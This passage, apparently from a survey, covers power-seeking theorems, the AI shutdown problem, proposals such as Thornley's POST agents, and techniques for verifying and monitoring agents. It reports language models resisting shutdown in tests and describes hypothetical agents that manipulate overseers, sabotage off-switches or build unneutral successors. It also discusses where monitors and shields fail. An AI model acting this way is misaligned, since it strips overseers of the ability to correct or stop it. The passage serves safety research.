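The argument assumes an optimal agent, one that finds the best history however rare. A real agent that searches only a few of the 3 × 10²⁹ histories may miss the one that makes survival worthwhile. Turner's later work with Prasad Tadepalli moved from optimal policies to more realistic ways of making decisions.

Counting goals gives the probability that an agent has a certain kind of goal only if all the rearrangements are equally likely, and designers don't choose goals that way. Suppose a developer's methods produce a goal that favours the frozen image half the time and a randomly rearranged goal otherwise. The agent then prefers the fatal flip slightly more than half the time, although that flip leads to only one of the 65 observation histories. A prior that favours simple goals could also change the proportions, because "stay switched off" is short to describe.

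The environment in the example is finite and deterministic. If events are random, an action leads to a probability distribution over histories, and the agent may be unable to produce every history it might want. Turner's general argument covers any finite set of such distributions, but whether one action offers more options than another depends on the details of the randomness. Extending the argument from the four-pixel example to AIXI, which considers infinitely many environments, is therefore a large step. Turner nevertheless suggested that giving AIXI a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function.

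In May 2023, Turner added a warning to the pixel argument. Turner wrote that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The argument had confused reward with utility. Developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, and the resulting network needn't have the reward as its goal. Counting reward functions is therefore a poor guide to what goals trained agents will have, and these agents don't follow optimal policies either. Turner expected the argument to mislead readers who hadn't understood this.

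### From keeping options open to seeking power

In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved related theorems for MDPs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their definition of the power of a state s:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For example, suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of its only possible state. An agent about to choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

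Turner and colleagues proved that if one state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most rearrangements of the rewards. They also proved that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most rearrangements. Shutdown offers only one future, so avoiding it is better under most rearrangements.

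Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk needs the claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he thinks Turner and colleagues establish something weaker. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could gain power in that sense to help people or save whales.

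Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the counting by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, most rearrangements favour entering it. The pixel example has the same result if the fatal flip instead gives the agent a simulated panel of five pixels for the remaining three steps. The agent then has 5³ = 125 observation histories in the simulation, compared with 64 in the real world, so about 66% of the rearranged goals favour the simulation.

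A defender can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the number of states is what matters. The example seems to undermine forecasts based only on counting states, but it is a weaker objection to arguments that start from a particular goal. A robot that wants to serve real coffee has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains.

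He also objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about that agent. If someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, we can swap the two numbers, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have wanted to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to be a criminal. To turn counts of rearrangements into probabilities, we need a theory of how training produces values.

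In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that such models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. As a small test in the 2026 paper, he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This shows that a model can recognise the moral objection, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do when it could act. Thorstad's criticism leaves open whether AI will seek power, but it does show that the theorems can't settle the question without further assumptions about training and values.

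In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees and places few restrictions on their goals. Every rearrangement of an agent's utilities must be equally likely, every range of utilities must have some chance of occurring, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that, under these assumptions, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

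Survival roughly fits this definition, since a living agent could usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing. But real choices often open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no general ranking by power. Tarsney's proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent excludes one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it picks one outcome to have probability 1/2, and the other three have probability 1/6 each.

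| Agent's values | Can exclude one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants the power to avoid it, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants the power to promote it. So predicting which position an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

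This difficulty matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive under almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, so Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little. The chance of gaining near-absolute power depends on facts about the world and can't be derived from a theorem about goals.

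Tarsney's main results concern goals over outcomes, and he leaves preferences about the agent's own actions for later work. He suggests that agents with such preferences might still be more likely to choose power on balance, since without further information an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. By Turner's symmetry argument, power loses this advantage if the agent can assign any value to any action-observation history and all rearrangements of those values are equally likely. If preferences about actions are only one part of the agent's goal and favour neither option on average, power still has an advantage because it offers a larger choice of outcomes. That advantage shrinks as the agent cares more about its actions and less about their results.

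## Whether preferences over histories can make an agent accept shutdown

Suppose an agent's only goal is the number of paperclips in the world at the end of the year. It expects 1,000 if it keeps running and 300 if someone switches it off in June. It then has a reason to prevent the shutdown, as long as doing so would leave more than 300 paperclips at the end of the year. The wishes of the person at the switch matter to the agent only if they affect the count.

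In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a kind of agent they called corrigible. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), such an agent must tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and must keep itself correctable as it changes. Most researchers add that it shouldn't try to get itself switched off, because an agent that did would be of little use.

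Making shutdown more attractive doesn't make an agent leave the shutdown button alone. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it blocks the button and 90% if it presses the button itself. If running is worth 10 and shutdown 8, leaving the button alone is worth 9 and blocking it 9.8, so the agent blocks it. If the designer raises the value of shutdown to 12, pressing the button is best, at 11.8. The agent has no reason to interfere only if shutdown is also worth exactly 10, and any news that changes one value but not the other gives it a reason again.

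The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. Most of his premises are familiar conditions on rational choice, such as transitivity, but one is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. A goal defined over histories can violate that premise.

Thorstad thinks many agents would violate it. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to, because the dog prefers the history "told to drop it, dropped it" to "told to drop it, ate it". A request to shut down can also be evidence that continuing to run is dangerous. Suppose running is worth 10 without a disaster and −100 with one, while shutting down is worth 8. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster from zero to 5%, running is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so shutting down is better. But this works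 only if the agent cares about the disaster and trusts the person who made the request.

### Caring about what happens along the way

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, argues that being able to turn an AI off isn't a fact about some future state, so an agent that cares only about future states is poorly suited to accepting shutdown. He sketches a paperclip maximiser that also cares about human control. It scores each plan on how well the plan matches "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores.

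For example, suppose a takeover scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, while a supervised factory scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the factory's total is 0.75 and the takeover's is 0.5. If paperclips have more than about 69% of the weight, the takeover has the higher total. So whether the proposal works depends on the weights, or on a stricter way of combining the scores.

The word "remain" is important because an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could disempower them now and hand control back later. Byrnes compares "remaining in control" to "going to the football game", a concept that covers what people do on the way as well as the result.

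Byrnes originally called such concerns "preferences over trajectories", but changed this to "other kinds of preferences" because it confused commenters. The change makes sense because a goal about the final state also ranks trajectories. Byrnes cares whether the agent's choice can depend on what happens during the plan as well as on the world afterwards.

Critics replied that this freedom wasn't new. The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues already defined utility over an action, an observation and a second action, the complete history of its three-step scenario. An earlier method by Stuart Armstrong, which tries to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, also used histories. Byrnes accepted the correction about Armstrong but maintains that these formal models contain nothing like the loose, learned concepts he has in mind.

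A more serious criticism is that nobody has defined "the humans will remain in control" mathematically, even for a toy environment. Byrnes agrees, and says that what the agent would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down is an open question. It could give plans that lead to such situations a lower score, or ask a human. He replies that people handle concepts like this all the time, and that he was rebutting a claim that the approach is doomed, not offering a finished plan. This seems fair, but most of the work remains to be done.

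A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a problem that more precise wording may not solve. Suppose the agent gets 2 points if the human never presses the button, 1 if the human presses it and the agent turns off, and 0 if the human presses it and the agent keeps running. The agent turns off if the human presses the button, but it scores higher by persuading the human never to press it. The designer wants it to be true that the agent would turn off if the human chose to press the button. As with the one-way bridge, a history in which the human never does so doesn't show whether this is true. Byrnes suggested giving low scores to histories that contain manipulation. The commenter replied that scoring the agent's own reasoning leads to self-reference, because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring way to reason is already reasoning in some other way.

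### Whether the concern for humans would last

Byrnes's agent might rewrite itself to drop its second concern. His answer in 2021 was that a plan to do so would score badly on keeping humans in control, so the agent wouldn't choose it, although it might still change by accident. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, considers three arguments that advanced AI will nevertheless end up caring only about future states:

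- Competition between AIs. An AI with no other concerns will beat one that has them. Byrnes expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks it could prevent rivals from appearing without being a pure maximiser. A million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do that, he suggests, and von Neumann cared about other things too.
- Competition within one AI. As the AI reflects, its concern for future states will crowd out the rest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, though he is unsure. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't treat friendship as a rule to get around, and uses all their intelligence to be one.
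- Training. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and in the limit that is an AI that pursues reward directly. Byrnes finds this "real and scary" for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn mainly from rewards. He hopes that a different type of reward function can avoid it, as he thinks the human brain does in producing compassion, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

In a comment on *Foom and Doom 2*, a critic wrote that the argument about competition within one AI was the closest to one they believed. Byrnes's reply shows that a mixed set of preferences can protect itself, but not that any particular mixture will. Without new techniques, he expects future AI to be ruthlessly indifferent to people.

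### What counts as an outcome

Turner showed in 2021 that accepting correction can conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or satisfy them trivially, depending on what counts as an outcome. In a simple case with three final states, A, B and C, an agent that disables its off-switch can go to whichever it likes. If it leaves the switch alone, a human sends it to one of them.

Suppose first that utility depends only on the final state. For the agent to prefer correction when the human will choose B, u(B) must be greater than the largest of u(A), u(B) and u(C), which is impossible. If correction only has to be no worse than disabling the switch, whatever the human chooses, all three utilities must be equal. The agent then has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to pursue any of the three outcomes over the others.

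The conflict disappears if utility also depends on actions and observations. The designer can give 0 to every history in which the agent disables the switch, and a positive value R(final state) to every other history. With R equal to 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the agent never disables the switch. This is possible because any behaviour is optimal for some utility function over such histories, but it prohibits only one specific action. The agent would still gain by persuading the human to choose A.

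### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops a different axiom, completeness. He proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where length is the number of steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal. Such an agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer when comparing two histories of 100 steps, but it has no preference between any history of 100 steps and any history of 200.

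This proposal defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A small improvement to one option needn't create a preference, as with the person who couldn't rank justice against mercy. If two histories differ in length, no improvement to one of them, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between them.

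An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley's argument that a POST agent won't do so has four steps:

1. Real choices are between lotteries, and a competent agent never completely rules out any length. Resisting might make an early shutdown 1% likely and allowing it 99% likely, but both options give some chance to the same lengths.
2. The agent has preferences only between lotteries of this kind. This follows from POST and three further conditions. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Its preferences don't go in circles. And if it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option is almost certainly better and never worse. Thornley shows that those clear cases would form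 a circle.
3. An agent that lacks a preference between several results won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias it.
4. So the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

In his example, a misaligned agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it.

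| Choice | Total if it shuts down after 1 step | Total if it shuts down after 2 steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each history length, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, and allows it. A neutral agent also allows shutdown whenever resisting would use up resources it could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case.

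### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option an agent should choose when one is better for a short run and the other for a longer run, and an agent that couldn't decide such cases would be useless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take $1 now, or invest and receive $3 at the second step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down after one step, and investing is better if it runs for two.

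Thornley therefore adds conditions. Among lotteries of any single length i, the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function uᵢ for that length. To compare utilities across lengths, he considers a lottery in which two lengths are equally likely. A gain at one length is as large as a gain at the other if the agent is indifferent between adding the first gain to the lottery and adding the second instead. Finally, the agent's preferences are transitive, and it is indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with an equally good part that has the same chances of each length.

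Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply Neutrality+. If X and Y give some chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X offers if the length turns out to be i. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear.

The investment example shows how the proof works. Investing is represented by (0, 3) and taking the dollar by (1, 1), with one number for each length. Neutrality implies that (0, 3) is better than (0, 2.8). Moving 1.2 units from the second length to the first turns (0, 2.8) into (1.2, 1.6), which is equally good because the scales match. Since (1.2, 1.6) is better than (1, 1) at both lengths, the agent invests, by transitivity.

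Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down, although it may know that it can. It still looks both ways before crossing the road, because a car accident isn't a shutdown signal and doesn't change the length of its history.

### Costs and loopholes

An agent that ignores its chance of surviving can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, working earns $1 and leaves a 99% chance of surviving to earn $100 more, while stealing earns $2 and leaves a 1% chance. The expected totals are $100 and $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether it is shut down early or survives. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law, but this helps only if the theft wasn't a catastrophe.

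An agent with incomplete preferences might also complete them to avoid trades that leave it worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

Neutrality has loopholes too:

- The agent may build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut it down.
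- Surviving after resisting may be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent would then expect 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2, resisting scores 0 + 10 against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown, and Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into it, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.
- The agent may arrange in advance to resist only after good news. In one case, it can build a robot that prevents shutdown if a coin lands the right way. Long histories then contain more of the lucky cases, and their average value rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while the value of short ones stays at $2. By Neutrality+, the robot is worth building if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley's remedy is to make such arrangements expensive.
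- The agent may build successors that aren't neutral. Thornley notes that exact copies would be neutral, and that training a different kind of successor would give the agent an alignment problem of its own.

These replies make resistance less likely, but several depend on contingent facts about the world, so the guarantee is weaker than the proof of Neutrality suggests.

### Training agents to be neutral

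To teach an agent POST, developers have to make it choose lengths at random. Their method, DReST, has the agent play the same short game several times and lowers the reward when it repeats a length. The agent can't remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them. If it plays twice and a repeated length earns 0.9 points instead of 1, always choosing the same length earns 1.9 points, while choosing by coin toss earns 1.95 on average.

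In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. They scored the agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of coins an agent is expected to collect, out of those available in an episode of that length. Neutrality is the entropy of the episode lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. It is 1 for an even split between two lengths and about 0.47 for a 90–10 split. The agents learned to do well on both measures.

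In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. With two standard learning algorithms, their grid agents scored 11% and 18% higher on Usefulness than agents with a conventional reward. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a new setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

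| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The result in the second row is encouraging because the models hadn't trained on this kind of choice. But a neutral agent should never give anything up to influence shutdown, so a probability of 0.30 is much too high. Over ten independent opportunities, a model with that probability would give something up to influence shutdown at least once about 97% of the time.

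The Usefulness scores also leave out the coins an agent gives up by being neutral. Thorstad points out that an agent can get a perfect score while passing up most of the coins, because it is compared only with other ways of playing a game of the same length. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while one that always extends the game gets 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off not having paid. Thornley replies to similar cases that the dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between lengths. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the user still ends up with fewer coins.

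Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. Clarifying them has fewer drawbacks than making an agent indifferent to how long it runs. However, these tests involved no serious harm, and they don't show how an agent would respond to a clear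 instruction that conflicted with a goal of its own.

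## How to check that an agent satisfies a history-based goal

The shutdown tests show what thirteen models did in one artificial setting. Someone who has to rely on an agent needs to know more, and checking an agent against a history-based goal can mean answering any of these questions:

- Does this policy meet the specification in this model of the environment? A designer can calculate the answer before the agent runs.
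- Is the running system violating the specification now? This requires observation.
- What goal does an agent have, if nobody can read it off the design? An observer has to infer it from behaviour or learn it by asking questions.

### Model checking, step by step

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system satisfies a formula. Fixing the agent's policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state.

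Suppose a coffee robot and its machine have four states. From "idle", the next state is "request" with probability 0.5, "idle" with probability 0.4, and "broken" with probability 0.1. From "request", the next state is "cup", where the robot serves a cup, with probability 0.9, and "broken" with probability 0.1. The state after "cup" is always "idle". A broken machine stays broken, and a sign on it stops people from making requests. The formula is G(request → F cup), which means that a cup must eventually follow every request.

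Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe the standard method, which has three steps:

1. Form the product. The automaton for this formula records whether an order is open, and it accepts a history if there are infinitely many steps with no open order. Five pairs are reachable: (idle, no order), (request, order), (cup, no order), (broken, no order) and (broken, order).
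2. Find the closed sets, meaning the end components of the chain, which a run never leaves once it has entered. Here, (broken, no order) is a closed set that satisfies the formula, and (broken, order) is one that violates it.
3. Compute the probability of reaching an accepting closed set. Let x be this probability from "idle" and y the probability from "request". Then x = 0.4x + 0.5y + 0.1 and y = 0.9x, which gives x = 2/3 and y = 0.6.

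The robot therefore satisfies the formula with probability 2/3. Both closed sets have the same world state, in which the machine is broken, so checking the final state couldn't distinguish success from failure.

Because the product can be enormous, Matsumoto and colleagues use the formula to shrink the chain. For example, reading "request, cup" leaves the automaton in the same state as reading "cup" alone, so one step can replace two. On standard benchmarks, their method was up to 18 times faster than Storm, a leading model checker. However, the number of states still multiplies with each component a designer adds.

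### Why the horizon has to be part of the claim

Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of an accident at every step. It gets through 1,000 steps safely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps the probability is about 0.005%, and over an infinite run it is zero. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, the risk per step must be no more than about one in 100,000.

An infinite run has a positive chance of being safe only if the risks at successive steps have a finite sum. If the risk starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 1% at each step, the sum is 0.1 and the robot has about a 90% chance of staying safe forever. In a finite Markov chain, this means the robot has to reach a closed set of states with no accidents. A claim that a policy is "99% safe" therefore needs to include the number of steps.

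### Certificates for neural policies

If the state consists of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, there are infinitely many states and no finite list of equations to solve. A certificate avoids this. It is a function V that gives every state a number and satisfies conditions that refer to only one step at a time. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use certificates for the task of reaching a target without entering an unsafe region, with probability at least ρ. V must never be negative, and:

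- V is at most 1 in every possible starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its average value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount.

For ρ = 0.95, V has to climb from 1 to 20 before the system can become unsafe. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of climbing that far. V also can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so in the remaining cases the system must eventually reach the target.

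For example, suppose a robot in a corridor moves one metre at each step, towards its dock with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. It starts 1 metre from the dock, and a staircase lies 5 metres from the dock. Let V = 3ˣ⁻¹, where x is the distance to the dock in metres. V is 1 at the start and 81 at the stairs, and each step multiplies it on average by 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3, or about 0.87. So the robot docks safely with probability at least 1 − 1/81, or about 98.8%, and the exact probability is about 99.7%.

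For a neural policy, V is usually a neural network too. One program trains V, and another checks the conditions on a grid of cells, using limits on how much the networks can vary within a cell. If a condition fails at some point, the first program uses that point as a counterexample and trains V again. Badings and colleagues proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999% this way.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, put the worst violation in each cell directly into the training objective, so that V is valid once the objective reaches zero. Their results show the current scale:

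| System | Dimensions of the state | Where the conditions hold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth process | 5 | Everywhere | 32 hours |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft, with a neural controller trained alongside V | 3 | Everywhere | 23 hours |
| Random growth process | 10 | All but about 0.013% of the state space | 1.5 minutes |

The checks in the first two rows guarantee a success probability of at least 95%. The check in the last row tests only a million sampled states, so it may miss a small region where the conditions fail. The bound on the success probability follows only if the conditions hold in every such region too. Exhaustive checking is impractical beyond about five dimensions because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten slices per dimension, five dimensions need 100,000 cells and ten need 10 billion.

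These tasks have only one stage. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) covers general temporal formulas by defining certificates on the product with an automaton. It proves that, with a suitable reward and under certain conditions, the value function of a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 already contains such a certificate. Since reinforcement learning estimates value functions, this could make certificates much easier to find.

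The researchers tested eight formulas on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, with one good and one bad policy for each. All the good policies had valid certificates and none of the bad ones did. The model checker PRISM confirmed these results. But the researchers calculated the value functions exactly from known probabilities, and they note that no existing method learns certificates from data for omega-regular goals in general. Methods for checking a neural policy against a goal that depends on a long history are therefore much less developed than methods for checking that an aircraft reaches a target.

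### Monitoring a running system

A monitor reads the history as it happens. It can report a violation of a safety condition, such as "never enter the laboratory", as soon as the robot goes in, but it can never report that "eventually serve coffee" has failed, because that is a liveness condition. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined a liveness condition in 1985 as one that every finite history can be extended to satisfy. They also proved that every condition on infinite histories is a combination of a safety condition and a liveness condition.

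Classical monitors output true, false or inconclusive. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found 43 of 97 common software specifications for which the output is inconclusive after every possible history. "A cup follows every request" has the same problem. The usual remedy is to add a deadline, such as a cup within ten steps, which turns the goal into a safety condition.

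Fischer proposes a monitor that gives a provisional verdict with a level of confidence. The monitor checks whether a system with only the states and transitions seen so far would satisfy the formula. The designer must supply a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. Suppose that limit is 1% and the robot has stayed in its dock for 1,000 steps. A system in which the robot can leave would be about 23,000 times less likely to produce that record than one in which it can't. For every finite system that meets the limit, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without bound, but an observer can't be certain when the verdict has become correct.

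A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves towards a target in small steps. The designer's model assumes that the robot slips backwards 25% of the time. In that model, its distance from the target falls on average, so the distance serves as a certificate. But the real route crosses a hill, where the robot slips more often.

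Their monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against the certificate. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes part of the money on each step. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 20. If the robot slips 25% of the time, the expected amount stays at 1, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the robot slips 50% of the time from the start, the money typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

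The full method opens new accounts along the way and can give more weight to recent and nearby observations, which helps it detect problems confined to one place. It can't detect problems on a hill the robot hasn't reached. An alarm also doesn't mean the robot will fail. If the robot slips 30% of the time, the original proof no longer applies, but the robot still makes progress.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any action after which safety is no longer certain. It can therefore prevent a fall down the stairs, whereas a monitor that reports the fall is too late to help. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018.

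To build a shield, the designer finds the states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe forever. Suppose a robot moving at three cells per step can reduce its speed by one at each step. If it brakes immediately, it travels 2 + 1 = 3 more cells before stopping. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The shield therefore blocks "keep going" when fewer than six free cells lie ahead.

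Shielding also works for history-based safety conditions if the designer applies it to the product of the environment model and the automaton. For example, a hospital robot that has been in an isolation room may not enter a ward until it has been disinfected. The robot is at the same door whether or not it has been disinfected, so the automaton's state determines whether the shield lets it enter.

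Shields can't enforce liveness, because a robot can obey every safety rule by never moving. They also can't remove all risk when no action is perfectly safe, so the designer has to accept some. If a shield permits any action with a risk of up to 0.001, the robot may have only the 37% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps calculated above.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Suppose two robots have served every order for 1,000 steps. One robot's goal is to serve every order forever. The other's is to serve every order for 1,000 steps and then lock the kitchen. If both act optimally, their records are the same, so the records can't show which robot has which goal. Watching for another 1,000 steps would reveal the second goal, but not a goal that calls for different behavior from step 2,001. Judging the first goal more likely because it is simpler requires assuming that agents tend to have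 simpler goals.

Assuming that the agent has limited memory is one way to make the problem solvable. The second robot's goal needs a reward machine with about a thousand states to count the steps, so an observer who knows that the robot's machine has at most ten states can rule out that goal.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, work out what an observer can learn under such a limit. The observer sees neither rewards nor labels, but knows the environment's dynamics and the agent's action probabilities after each history up to some length. If two histories end in the same place but the agent then acts differently, the reward machine must be in a different state after each. A logic solver searches for reward machines and labelling functions that are consistent with all these differences.

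Histories longer than |S|u² steps provably add no information about the machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. In one example, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a 4 × 4 grid, and its machine has four states. The bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but nine steps were enough to recover the machine's transitions and the division of the grid into rooms. The solver found 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of states and labels.

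Even nine steps produced about 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to distinguish. Choosing informative pairs reduced this to about 292,000. In a second task, the method identified which cells the robot treated as a danger zone, without prior information that one existed.

This result is strong, but it assumes very favourable conditions. The agent has to be optimal for its goal, under a definition of optimality that includes a fixed amount of randomness, and a real observer would have to estimate its action probabilities from a limited number of runs. Different machines can also make the same policy optimal, as with the agent that could reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one building may lead to different behaviour in another.

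### Learning a goal from comparisons

Asking questions can reveal more than watching, because the questioner can choose histories that would rarely happen. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), a program called REMAP learns a state machine using queries to a teacher about which of two sequences is better. Suppose the teacher prefers "request, wait, silence, serve" to "silence, wait, silence, serve". Both sequences end with the same three items, so the machine must be in different states after "request" and after "silence".

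Comparisons show the order of the rewards but not their sizes, so REMAP also proposes complete machines. The teacher either accepts a machine or gives a sequence for which the machine's value is wrong, along with the correct value. If the teacher answers consistently, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine after a number of questions polynomial in the size of the problem.

If a person can't confirm that a machine is right for every sequence, REMAP can test it on random sequences instead. If the machine gives the right value on 299 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of sequences drawn the same way. But that 1% could include every sequence with a rare emergency, and the guarantee doesn't cover a teacher who gives inconsistent answers. REMAP also learns the teacher's goal, which may differ from that of an agent that has already been trained.

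### Wrong labels and wrong models

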